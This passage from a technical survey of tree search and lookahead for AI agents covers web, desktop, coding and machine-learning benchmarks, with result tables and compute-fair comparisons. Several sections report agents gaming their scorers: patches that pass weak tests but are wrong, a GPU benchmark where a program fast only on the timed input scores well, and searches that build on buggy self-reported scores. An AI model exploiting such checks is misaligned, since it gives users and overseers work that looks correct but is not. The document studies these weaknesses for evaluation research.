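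| Tutorial | 57.4% | 71.0% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| Tutorial, text predictions one step ahead | 54.0% | 71.7% | 35.3% | 42.6% |
| Tutorial, real screenshots one step ahead | 57.5% | 70.7% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| Tutorial, real screenshots three steps ahead | 58.0% | 72.3% | 42.4% | 49.9% |

The tutorials improved performance by 6 to 22 points. Adding text predictions to them brought no reliable further gain, and on ScienceBoard it lowered performance by about five points. Even adding the real screenshots brought no statistically significant improvement over the tutorial alone.

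Without a tutorial, the real screenshots did help. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 43.8% of the OSWorld tasks within 15 steps with no lookahead, 44.7% with real screenshots one step ahead and 48.0% with two. This fits the perfect-prediction column in the table of invented values, where more depth is better. WebDreamer's text predictions lowered success to 41.4% at one step and 40.1% at two, while R-WoM's raised it slightly, to 44.2% at one step and 44.9% at two.

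With the tutorial, seeing two real steps ahead no longer helped (51.6% against 51.7%). The tutorial and the lookahead therefore seem to have given the agent much the same thing, probably knowledge of how the application responds. A text world model built from the agent's own model couldn't provide that knowledge because it had the same gaps.

Real screenshots could still help when a tutorial was incomplete. In Celestia, an astronomy program, one tutorial listed three ways to travel to Neptune as if they were interchangeable, and the agent without lookahead tried the first and failed the task. Looking two real steps ahead raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success on the 33 Celestia tasks from 28% to 41%. With the same lookahead, however, its success on 26 tasks in Lean, a proof assistant, fell from 15% to zero.

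The judge often failed to use foresight, so the study doesn't show that foresight is useless. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini label 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. Most commonly, the agent misjudged whether the task was complete. The next most common problem was that the judge didn't recognise which action made progress, and often repeated one that had already failed. The study tested only prompted Qwen models, and a judge trained to compare futures might do better.

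A tutorial written for the exact task also gives an agent more help than it would usually have. A different model wrote most of these tutorials after seeing the starting screen, so they may have supplied a better plan as well as facts about the software. However, on the 110 tasks that had both kinds of tutorial, Qwen3-VL-32B did about as well with the human-verified ones (74.5% against 75.0%). An agent with an unusual task may find no tutorial of either kind.

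Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similar difficulties in games, navigation and simulated robot tasks. They let nine models choose when to try actions in an exact copy of the environment. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring a simulation before each action made results worse still.

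The agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Another, simpler cause may be that each simulated action in the published algorithm uses up one of the agent's limited steps, leaving fewer for real actions.

### Trained world models

Among trained world models, Gu and colleagues' Dreamer-7B shows the clearest gains. To collect training data, they had a program click, type and hover more or less at random on web pages at about 1.2 million URLs. A larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, compared the screenshots from before and after each action and described what had changed. They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million of these descriptions and used the resulting model in WebDreamer.

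| World model | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 26.0% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.0% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.0% | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| Dreamer-7B | 35.0% | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

Training added four to five points on each benchmark and made the small model outperform one ten times its size. Training on another 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site raised its score on that benchmark to 23.2%. The extra examples helped on the classifieds and shopping sites but not on the forum, whose long pages of text are harder to predict. These gains fit the argument about information, because the training data consisted of observations from real sites.

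Tang and colleagues also found gains from a trained world model, but they found that training data was better used to train a ranker. Their main world model, Code2World-8B, writes code that draws the predicted next screen of a phone. The ranker scores each proposed action from the current screen alone. They trained it on about 26,000 recorded steps to recognise the reference action. The table gives success on 116 AndroidWorld tasks, averaged over three runs.

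| Model that proposes actions | Its own first choice | Prompted judge with predictions | Trained ranker, no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 46.6% |

This comparison favours the ranker, since nobody trained the judge that read the predictions. To make it fair, the researchers trained a second ranker on the same examples and also gave it the predicted screens. Its chance of scoring a matching action above a non-matching one differed from the first ranker's by less than 0.1 percentage points. That test covers single decisions, and Tang and colleagues note that better ranking doesn't always lead to more completed tasks.

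On MiniWob, a set of small web tasks, the better method depended on which of two models was used. Qwen3-VL-8B had a success rate of 38.9% with predictions and 32.0% with a ranker trained on web data. Qwen3-VL-235B did better with the ranker, at 44.4% compared with 40.8% for predictions.

The quality of the judge probably explains why predictions helped in WebDreamer but added nothing to the trained ranker. A prompted judge may need to see each action's predicted consequences, while a trained one has already learned which actions tend to be right. A weak judge can't use predictions. Given the same predicted screens, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the reference action 2.5 points more often than the agent did with its first choice, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 1.4 points less often.

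A world model can keep its prediction in an internal representation instead of describing a whole screen. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) takes this approach and reports consistent gains over agents without a world model. Its model was also much faster than world models that generate images.

*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses predicted pages to train an agent before it visits the real site. It runs MCTS over pages written by a trained world model and turns the results into about 4,000 training examples. Some examples show a path to the goal, and others show the agent going back from a mistake. To keep the simulated site consistent, the program stores each predicted page under its address and reuses it when another branch reaches that address. This would miss any change that leaves the address the same, such as a new item on a comparison list.

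After this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.9% of the tasks on a smaller version of WebArena. The same model solved 11.2%, about five fewer tasks, after training on 7,400 attempts recorded on real sites. But the WebSynthesis agent had also first been trained to read page structure. With that preliminary training, the agent trained on real attempts also solved 14.9%, so the simulated attempts matched the real ones with roughly half as many examples.

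## Search over code repositories and machine-learning experiments

A coding agent rarely has to predict what an edit will do, because it can copy the files, make the edit and run the program. Copying a repository takes little time or storage, and nobody outside the sandbox sees the copy, so the agent avoids most of the difficulty of restoring a website to an earlier state. Running the code returns an error message, a list of failed tests or, for a machine-learning program, a score on data held back from training. LATS used test results as feedback on the short functions of HumanEval. Later searches work on whole repositories, or on training runs that can last for hours.

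Copying the files does not save running programs. Candidates can also take so long to run that the search tries very few. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, estimate that an agent that waits for each heavy machine-learning experiment to finish can try roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day. Even a program that passes every available test may not do what the user asked.

### SWE-Search

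*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall et al., 2024) applied MCTS to fixing real software issues. Each edge of the tree is an action, such as searching the code, planning or editing a file. A commit tree modelled on Git stores the repository's state at each node, so the search can return to any earlier version. Restoring only the files is probably enough if the agent's test runs finish before its next step. The agent can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but it can't see the benchmark's hidden tests.

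To choose the next node, the program adds two terms to UCT:

V(s, a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ) + α · e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ · √d

Here d is the depth of the node, and C, α, β and γ are constants. The third term is a bonus that fades with depth, and the fourth is a penalty that grows with it. These two terms matter because the program compares nodes across the whole tree. They would cancel if it compared only siblings, which have the same depth. The program also abandons a branch after several low scores in a row.

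V comes from a language model that reads the path so far, the relevant files and any test results, then writes a score and an explanation. When the search returns to the parent node, the explanation goes into the prompt for the next action. Without it, the agent often did nearly the same thing again. In one issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent edited the code, ran tests that passed, and stopped. The scoring model gave this attempt a low value because the tests seemed to miss some cases. On the second try, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then resolved the issue with further edits.

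At first, the scorer gave low scores to intermediate steps that searched the code, even when they had found the right file. Separate scoring prompts for searching, planning and editing largely fixed this.

The search ends with up to five finished patches. Several model calls then argue for different patches, and a judge picks one. When one of the patches was right, this debate picked it 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the value function alone.

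The test was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from the same source as SWE-bench Verified. The agent without tree search had the same tools and could move just as freely between planning, searching and editing.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 |
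| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 |

Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23%, but their percentages divide each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search, as is usual, gives about 30%. (A second table in the paper lists Llama at 21.0% with search, which would make its gain larger still.)

With GPT-4o, choosing a correct patch whenever the search had produced one would have raised the result only from 31.0% to 34.0%, so most of the remaining failures were issues for which the search never produced a correct patch. The table also compares one ordinary attempt with a search of up to 100 iterations, so some of the gain may come simply from having several patches to choose from.

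### Searching without restoring a state

SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, works inside a Docker container, where its commands may start background processes. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, argue that a program can't reliably save and restore such a container. The standard Linux tool for this may lose shared memory and the links between processes. Replay means compiling the code and running the tests again, and the result can differ because it depends on timing and the system clock. (The snapshot systems of 2026 have since removed much of this obstacle.)

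They tested two methods that never return to an earlier state. Both rely on a critic, a model trained to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed if the agent takes a given action.

- One-step lookahead: as in Lin and colleagues' *QLASS*, the agent proposes several actions at each step, here usually four, and executes only the one with the highest score.
- Trajectory selection: this is best-of-n, with each attempt in a new container. The critic's score for an attempt's final action decides which one the program submits.

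Lookahead never runs the actions it rejects, so there is nothing to undo. Those actions also provide no feedback, so lookahead isn't an environment search in the full sense.

To train the critic, the researchers collected 80,000 attempts at 6,500 issues from other Python repositories, each labelled 1 if it solved the issue and 0 if not. The training targets blended this final result with the critic's estimates for later steps, which worked better than either alone. The agent was a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained on successful attempts.

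Most tests used 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified. If an attempt ended before the agent submitted a patch, for example because it ran out of context, the program restarted it up to ten times. The first results column gives the results without these restarts.

| Method | Qwen, no restarts | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 26.8% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
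| Selection among 5 attempts | 27.2% | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection among 10 attempts | 31.3% | 37.6% | – |
| Both, 5 attempts | 36.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, 10 attempts | 41.7% | 44.1% | – |

The two methods work better together than separately, and combining them nearly doubled the success rate. With Qwen, a single attempt with lookahead did as well as choosing among five attempts. It probably used much less compute, since agents use most of their compute to read their long history rather than to write extra actions. The advantage of lookahead shrank as the number of attempts grew. With GPT-4o, selection did better than lookahead, but each problem changes the success rate by two percentage points here, and the researchers ran selection only once.

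The Qwen agent solved 40.8% of all 500 problems with eight candidate actions per step and 15 attempts. Using more than eight candidates did not improve the result further with this critic. Lookahead also raised the critic's average score for failed attempts, another case of a search selecting for its scorer's mistakes. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic on such attempts.

Choosing among several attempts helps more when the scorer is better. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter verifier writes a predicted test report before judging a patch. Using this verifier to choose among eight attempts raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

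*SWE-Replay* (2026) offers some evidence that replay can be worthwhile despite its errors, a question Zainullina and colleagues left open. Its method starts new attempts from selected steps of earlier ones. It solved more SWE-bench Verified problems than repeated independent attempts, at up to 17.4% lower cost.

### When the tests miss the requirement

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. Fixing an issue with escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, requires a matching change to urlize(), which processes text further along. A patch that changes only escape() passes every test, because the tests check that function's output and never run urlize().

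Wrong patches commonly pass a benchmark's tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all their tests in SWE-bench Verified. For 26.8% of these patches, the auditor found a test that the patch failed and the developers' own fix passed. Some of them may have handled an unspecified case in a different but reasonable way, so the share of wrong patches could be lower. *UTBoost* (2025) examined 26 problems in the benchmark with inadequate tests and found that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

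Those figures are for the benchmark's final tests. The tests that an agent can run during a search are often weaker still, because the tests written for the issue itself are hidden from it. If the search submits the first patch that passes, generating more candidates doesn't make that patch more likely to be right, as with any scorer that accepts some wrong attempts. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes code that no test runs from code that the tests run but check too loosely. A coverage tool can find code that no test runs, but to find the loosely checked code, a person or model has to work out what the correct behavior is from the issue, as the scorer did in the SymPy example.

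A numerical score has the same weakness. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that times GPU programs on one fixed input. An agent can get a good score with a program that is fast on that input but slow or broken on others.

### AIDE: a tree of complete scripts

Machine-learning tasks suit tree search even better than software repair does in one respect, because each candidate can be a complete, runnable script. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) searches a tree whose nodes are Python scripts, so it can backtrack by opening another file. It scores each script by the validation performance of the model the script trains, regardless of the steps that led to the script.

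At each step, a fixed rule decides what the language model should do:

1. Draft a new script, if there aren't yet enough first drafts.
2. Otherwise debug a broken script, unless it has already been through too many repairs.
3. Otherwise improve the best working script by making one change, such as a different optimiser.

The prompt contains the chosen script and a short summary of earlier attempts with their scores. Each improvement makes only one change, so that its effect can be measured. Apart from the first drafts and the repairs, the search is greedy, always building on the current best script.

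MLE-bench contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. An agent earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, won them in 4.4%. On the 22 easier competitions known as MLE-bench Lite, o1-preview on its own won medals in 7.6% of attempts, compared with 36.4% when it used AIDE. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree search, because AIDE also let the model run and repair its scripts, and the share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%.

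These scores are now far out of date. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of all 75 competitions, with 48 hours per competition, compared with 16.9% for AIDE with o1-preview.

The evaluation organisation METR also tested AIDE on seven AI research tasks. AIDE was ahead of human experts at six hours, but the experts caught up when given more time. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the greedy rule, which can get stuck on a script that no single change improves. On one task, AIDE kept making small repairs instead of trying a new strategy.

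### Search policy and editing operators

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested whether more exploration would improve on AIDE's greedy search. It separated AIDE's search policy, which chooses the script to work on, from its operators, the prompts that draft, debug or improve scripts. The main tests used DeepSeek-R1 on MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt.

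The search policy made almost no difference with AIDE's own operators. MCTS with three exploration constants did about as well as the greedy rule, as did an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of scripts and replaces the weakest. The researchers then wrote new operators with three changes. They prompted the model for simple ideas at first and more complex ones as a node gained children. The model received only the sibling scripts when drafting or improving, which encouraged different approaches, but received the whole chain of earlier repairs when debugging. The researchers also prompted it to reason at more length.

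| Change | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview, moved to Meta's software environment | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| New operators, still with greedy search (R1) | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| MCTS instead of greedy search, with the new operators (R1) | 45.5% | about 47% |

The operators added almost six points, and MCTS added about one and a half. With o3 as the model, the agent won about as many medals with MCTS as with greedy search. The largest gain in the table came from more reliable software for running the agent's scripts. Someone comparing two research agents that each use their own software could easily mistake such a gain for the benefit of a better search.

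*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by giving six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments per attempt. In each of the 18 tasks, the agent tries to improve an existing machine-learning method. The score is the improvement on hidden test data, as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results.

| Agent | Search | Average improvement |
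|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps a change only if it helps | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Mostly greedy tree search | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Several separate lines of work | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 |

The simplest agent almost tied with the best tree search, and Meta's MCTS agent shared last place. But the shared editor replaced parts of each agent's original design, which may have hurt some agents more than others.

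Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well where many small changes help and stalls where most changes fail. After seeing the results, they divided the tasks into these two groups, and Autoresearch came first on one and sixth on the other. They then built an agent that starts with greedy search and opens several branches once progress stops. It averaged 0.208. Its lead is small given how much the results varied between attempts, but it fits the explanation.

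### Overfitting a search to its validation score

A search that tries many scripts and keeps the one with the best validation score tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose 100 scripts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the search measures each on 1,000 examples. Each measurement has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will appear about 83% accurate, although it is no better than the rest. Scripts that share the same validation examples make similar errors, which reduces the effect. But a search also builds on its lucky scripts, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that after many such rounds the gap between validation and true performance can in principle become large.

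Toledo and colleagues used test scores as oracle feedback to measure how much agents lose by relying on validation scores. Picking the final script by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. For MCTS and evolutionary search, using test scores throughout the search brought no further gain, so validation scores were adequate for guiding these searches but not for choosing the final script. Greedy agents did gain more from test scores during the search. No real selection method could achieve the full gain, because choosing by test score also favors scripts that scored well on the test data by chance.

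In 90-hour runs, the MCTS agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. The greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then also fell, while validation scores kept rising.

The follow-up study, *AIRA2*, traces most of this decline to unreliable measurement. In the earlier set-up, each script chose its own validation split and reported its own score, so scores were not strictly comparable. A bug could produce a perfect score, and the search would build on the broken script. The new system uses one fixed split for the whole search and scores every script in a separate container. It trains on 80% of the labelled data, uses 10% to guide the search, and keeps the last 10% for the final choice. The agent never sees the labels in either 10% portion.

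Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs. The table gives the average percentile rank among human entrants.

| Version | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Scripts report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts, best one kept | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Reliable scoring added 15 points after one day and almost 20 after three, though the paper's text gives slightly smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing the final script with the untouched 10% instead of the 10% that guided the search made only a marginal difference. The untouched 10% should have worked much better if the search had overfitted its validation data. The researchers add that true overfitting could still appear with more compute.

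They also point out that the noise may have hidden differences between search policies in the 2025 study. With reliable scores, the search method did matter. The full system, an evolutionary search in which new scripts build on high-ranking earlier ones, gained four points between the first day and the third. Independent attempts on the same eight GPUs gained about one point and ended close to the evolutionary search on a single GPU.

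## Checking a tree search against simpler uses of the same compute

Unlike *AIRA2*, many studies of tree search compare the search only with one ordinary attempt, which uses far less compute. A gain over one attempt shows that extra compute helped, but a simpler method given the same compute might have done as well.

### Setting up a fair test

1. Give every method the same model, prompts and tools.
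2. Measure tokens, tool calls and time, and match the methods on each one separately.
3. Run the simpler methods that could use the same budget: one longer rollout, best-of-n with the search's own scorer, and a text search that compares written plans before each action.
4. Keep the benchmark's answers and rewards away from every method until the final grading.
5. Run all methods on the same tasks, and use several hundred if the expected difference is only a few points.

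The first step matters because prompts and tools can change a score by more than most searches do. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the desktop benchmark OSWorld, lists several agents built on Claude Opus 4.5. They scored between 66.0% and 76.3% with one attempt per task and a limit of 100 steps. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a larger gap. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the program that connects a model to its tasks, and 62.7% with a neutral one. In WebOperator's ablation, too, better actions accounted for more of the gain than the tree did.

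Each baseline in the third step tests a different explanation for the tree search's gain. The agent may only have needed more steps, as in *Thinking vs. Doing*, where a prompt to check again raised success. It may have needed more tries, which Koh and colleagues tested with re-ranking, or it may only have needed to compare its options before acting. In the longer rollout, the agent has to actually take more steps, because raising the step limit changes nothing if it stops early.

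For the fifth step, suppose the search solves 12.5% of tasks that the baseline fails, and fails 7.5% that the baseline solves. The difference is five points. Over N tasks, its standard error is

√(0.125 + 0.075 − 0.05²) / √N ≈ 0.44 / √N

A measured difference of five percentage points is then statistically significant at the 95% level with about 300 tasks. If the two methods ran on separate sets of tasks, with success rates near 50%, each set would need about 770 tasks.

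### An example in which the winner changes

The numbers in this example are invented. An ordinary attempt takes ten actions, each using 2,000 tokens and six seconds, for a total of 20,000 tokens and one minute. A tree search executes 30 such actions. It uses another 2,000 tokens and two seconds to score each result, and it restores a saved virtual machine 12 times at 20 seconds each. The search uses 30 tool calls, 120,000 tokens and eight minutes in total. It solves 45% of tasks.

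Best-of-n solves 40% of tasks with three attempts, 43% with four, 47% with six and 49% with eight. (The cost of judging the finished attempts is small here, so the example leaves it out.)

| What the test matches | Attempts for the same cost | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 40% | 45% |
| Tokens | 6 | 47% | 45% |
| Time, with attempts run one after another | 8 | 49% | 45% |
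| The same, with nearly instant snapshots | 4 | 43% | 45% |

The search does better than the independent attempts if tool calls are the scarce resource, for example because each one is a paid request. It does worse if tokens are limited, because it uses half of them on scoring. If time is limited, the result depends on how fast the program can restore a state and whether the independent attempts can run in parallel. If they can, they do better, because all eight finish in about a minute.

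### How TreeFlex chooses where to resume

Li and colleagues report enough about TreeFlex's compute use to carry out much of this test. One model plays two roles. In the first, called Reflection, it receives the task and a short summary of every node, picks a node, and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program restores that node, and the same model, now in the Execution role, carries out the instruction with the usual tools. Execution ends by saving a new node or proposing an answer. Reflection then approves the answer or picks another node, up to ten times in all.

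No value function scores the nodes. For research questions, Reflection is prompted to continue from the latest useful node if the next step depends on what was established there, from an earlier node to drop a later assumption, or from the root to start an independent line of work.

In one search, the agent had to name a song from clues about its video, an article and the composer's birth date. It soon proposed the right song, but gave a date for the video without evidence. In the next segment, it found press releases from December 2015 and mistook them for a contradiction, although the question allowed any December from 2013 to 2016. Reflection restarted from the root, found no rival song, and returned to the node with the press releases. There, Execution found that 2015 was within the range, and the agent submitted the answer in the next segment.

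Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to do this with reinforcement learning, giving one reward for each complete search. They trained two other agents from the same model. One keeps everything in a single context. The other, FoldAgent, shortens its context by handing subtasks to temporary branches and keeping only a report from each, but it can't restore an earlier state. Each agent answered 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions eight times.

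| Trained agent | Average accuracy | At least one of 8 right | Tokens generated | Retrieval calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single context, 32,768 tokens | 41.5% | 56.0% | 829 | 5.4 |
| Single context, 254,000 tokens | 42.7% | 54.7% | 1,501 | 8.0 |
| FoldAgent | 42.8% | 55.3% | 1,990 | 12.8 |
| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 66.0% | 5,677 | 30.4 |

TreeFlex made between five and six times as many retrieval calls as the single-context agent with the same limit. Majority voting over five attempts by that agent used 27.0 calls and reached 44.0%. Eight attempts used more calls and more generated tokens than one TreeFlex search but reached only 44.8%. TreeFlex therefore beats voting over single-context attempts whether compute is measured in calls or generated tokens.

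The comparison with FoldAgent is closer. Three FoldAgent attempts generate about as many tokens as one TreeFlex search, and voting over them reached 45.3%, which is 3.5 points below TreeFlex (95% interval for the gap: −0.9 to 8.0). Voting over eight attempts reached about 49.3%, slightly above TreeFlex's score. The eight attempts used more than three times as many retrieval calls as one TreeFlex search, but they could run in parallel, while TreeFlex works through its segments one at a time. If only elapsed time mattered, FoldAgent with voting would probably be at least as good.

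These token counts leave out the text the models read, which is often most of an agent's token use. The baselines also had no scorer to choose among their answers. At least one of eight single-context attempts was right on 56.0% of questions, so a good scorer could have done much better than the 44.8% from voting.

Li and colleagues sorted the questions by how often a separate run of the single-context agent had answered them correctly, and the gain came mostly from the harder questions.

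| Difficulty | Questions | Single context | TreeFlex | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58 | 90.5% | 92.7% | 0.8 points |
| Medium | 25 | 28.5% | 42.0% | 2.3 points |
| Hard | 67 | 3.9% | 13.4% | 4.2 points |

The sorting explains part of this pattern, since the easy questions left little room for improvement. But TreeFlex also searched more on hard questions, making 29.9 searches per question against 8.9 on easy ones, while the single-context agent made fewer than four at every difficulty level.

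### TreeFlex on software tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex only with FoldAgent, using Qwen3.5-9B and three attempts at each of the 500 problems.

| System | Before training | After training | At least one of 3 right, after training | Minutes per attempt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 31.7% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 6.4 |
| FoldAgent with a new prompt | 49.5% | 45.2% | 58.2% | 10.0 |
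| TreeFlex | 51.1% | 54.9% | 68.0% | 29.3 |

The second row shows how much a prompt can affect the result. With its original prompt, the untrained FoldAgent opened a branch in only two of 1,500 attempts, and 96% of attempts ended at the context limit. The researchers wrote a second prompt with instructions to open a series of small branches, each with one checkable result. This raised FoldAgent's success by almost 18 points and cut the untrained TreeFlex's lead from 19 points to 1.6, small enough that it could be due to chance.

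Training then lowered the score of the reprompted version, so the trained TreeFlex leads FoldAgent's best result by 5.4 points. However, one TreeFlex attempt takes about 29 minutes, while three attempts by the trained FoldAgent with its original prompt take about 19 minutes in total. At least one of those three attempts was right on 57.8% of problems, so a selector would have to pick the right patch in 95% of those cases to match TreeFlex's 54.9%. The debate in SWE-Search had a success rate of 84%, which would give about 49% here. TreeFlex would probably keep its lead at equal time, but a better selector could reverse the result.

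### Is the gain due to search or to a shorter context?

Unlike an ordinary agent, TreeFlex can go back, but it also starts each segment from a selected part of the history, has a second role review every proposed answer, and works for longer. Any of these other differences could produce the gain without a tree.

Versions that branched more did not tend to score higher, which is evidence against going back being the main cause. Li and colleagues trained seven versions with different settings, once each. By the end of training, the share of searches with at least one branching node ranged from 44% to 83%, while test accuracy ranged only from 44.2% to 48.8%. The correlation between the two is almost exactly zero. Seven runs are too few to rule out a modest effect, but they show no sign of a large one.

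The software results point the same way:

| Version of TreeFlex | Attempts that returned to an earlier node | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.0% | 51.1% |
| Trained, every token weighted equally | 24.7% | 52.1% |
| Trained, every search weighted equally | 12.2% | 54.9% |

The best version of TreeFlex almost never backtracked, and in nearly 88% of its attempts the tree was a single path with saved points along it. These attempts differed from FoldAgent's mainly in how often they finished. TreeFlex ended 90% of them with a fix it had approved, while the trained FoldAgent with its original prompt declared itself finished in only 17% of its own. When its context fills up, TreeFlex shortens it and continues, which probably explains more of its lead on software tasks than search does.

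For research questions, the evidence is mixed. Giving the single-context agent 254,000 tokens raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so lack of room wasn't its main problem. Irrelevant text could still have lowered its accuracy, because a larger context doesn't remove it. FoldAgent does, and with an untrained 30-billion-parameter model it gained 3.5 points over a single context, compared with 5.7 for TreeFlex. With the trained 4-billion-parameter model, FoldAgent gained only 1.3 points, compared with 7.3 for TreeFlex.

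TreeFlex also looked at more documents than a single-context attempt did. One TreeFlex search opened 5.2 different documents and read 34% of those that the benchmark marks as evidence. Eight single-context attempts together opened 5.3 and also read 34%, because they kept returning to the same few documents. The single-context agent therefore lacked new queries, which an agent might write without a tree if a prompt told it to continue and try something different. Giving the agent a larger context didn't test this, since it still stopped after eight retrieval calls on average.

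Running two more versions would separate the causes. One would keep TreeFlex's roles, summaries and ten segments, but always continue from the latest node. The other would keep one context and continue until it had made 30 retrieval calls. Until someone runs them, TreeFlex's results are good evidence that the complete system works, but only weak evidence that backtracking helps.

### Searching on a tight budget

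A tree search can also do worse than a simpler method in a fair comparison because it uses a small budget badly. Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, study searches limited to tens or hundreds of evaluations. Each node is a complete candidate, such as a prompt, a program or the structure of a molecule, so the search can return to an earlier node without restoring an environment.

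When branches have few visits, the exploration term in UCT can outweigh differences in their scores. Suppose one branch averages 0.75 after three visits and another averages 0.70 after two. With an exploration constant of √2, UCT adds 1.04 to the first and 1.27 to the second, so it picks the second branch, despite its lower average, because that branch has one fewer visit.

Their method, ExTS, makes three changes to MCTS. It rescales the scores r to run from 0 to 1 and then stretches the differences near the top:

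φ(r) = (e^(r/T) − 1) / (e^(1/T) − 1)

With T = 0.5, a score halfway up the range becomes 0.27. Before ExTS opens another branch at a node, it estimates the branch's value by sampling from earlier results below that node. It opens the branch only if this estimate, with its exploration bonus, beats the best existing child. A non-root node in the bottom quarter of scores can have only one child. Like Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, ExTS uses scores to allocate a small budget.

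With equal numbers of evaluations, the benefit of ExTS varied widely across tasks. Prompts that ExTS wrote for HotpotQA scored 64.9%, compared with 58.6% for an earlier search. On HoVeR, a fact-checking task, the scores were 50.5% and 50.3%. On 182 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ExTS solved 46.2% and standard MCTS solved 45.6%, a difference of about one problem. Changing the exploration constant in standard MCTS never raised its score above 45.6%.

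One experiment includes a chain without branches, which always revises its latest version. The task was to improve, in 20 rounds, a workflow of model calls for DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs of text.

| Method | F1 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 89.3 | $36.70 |
| AFlow, an earlier search | 87.9 | $26.09 |
| ExTS | 91.0 | $15.26 |

Over the same number of rounds, the earlier search scored lower than the chain but cost less. ExTS scored 1.7 points higher than the chain, but the chain's own results varied by about that much between runs. The difference in cost is much clearer. Each round of the chain reads a longer history than the last, so if a round's cost grows in proportion to that history, $15.26 would pay for only about 13 of the chain's 20 rounds.

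### Deciding when to search

An agent can also save compute by searching only at some steps. A common rule starts a search when the model is uncertain, for example when the entropy of its next tokens is high, which means that the probability is spread over many options. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested whether uncertainty really shows where extra search helps. They defined the value of searching in state s as

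U(s) = E[R | searched action] − E[R | ordinary action]

where R is the final reward. They then measured the rank correlation between entropy and U.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| WebShop | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

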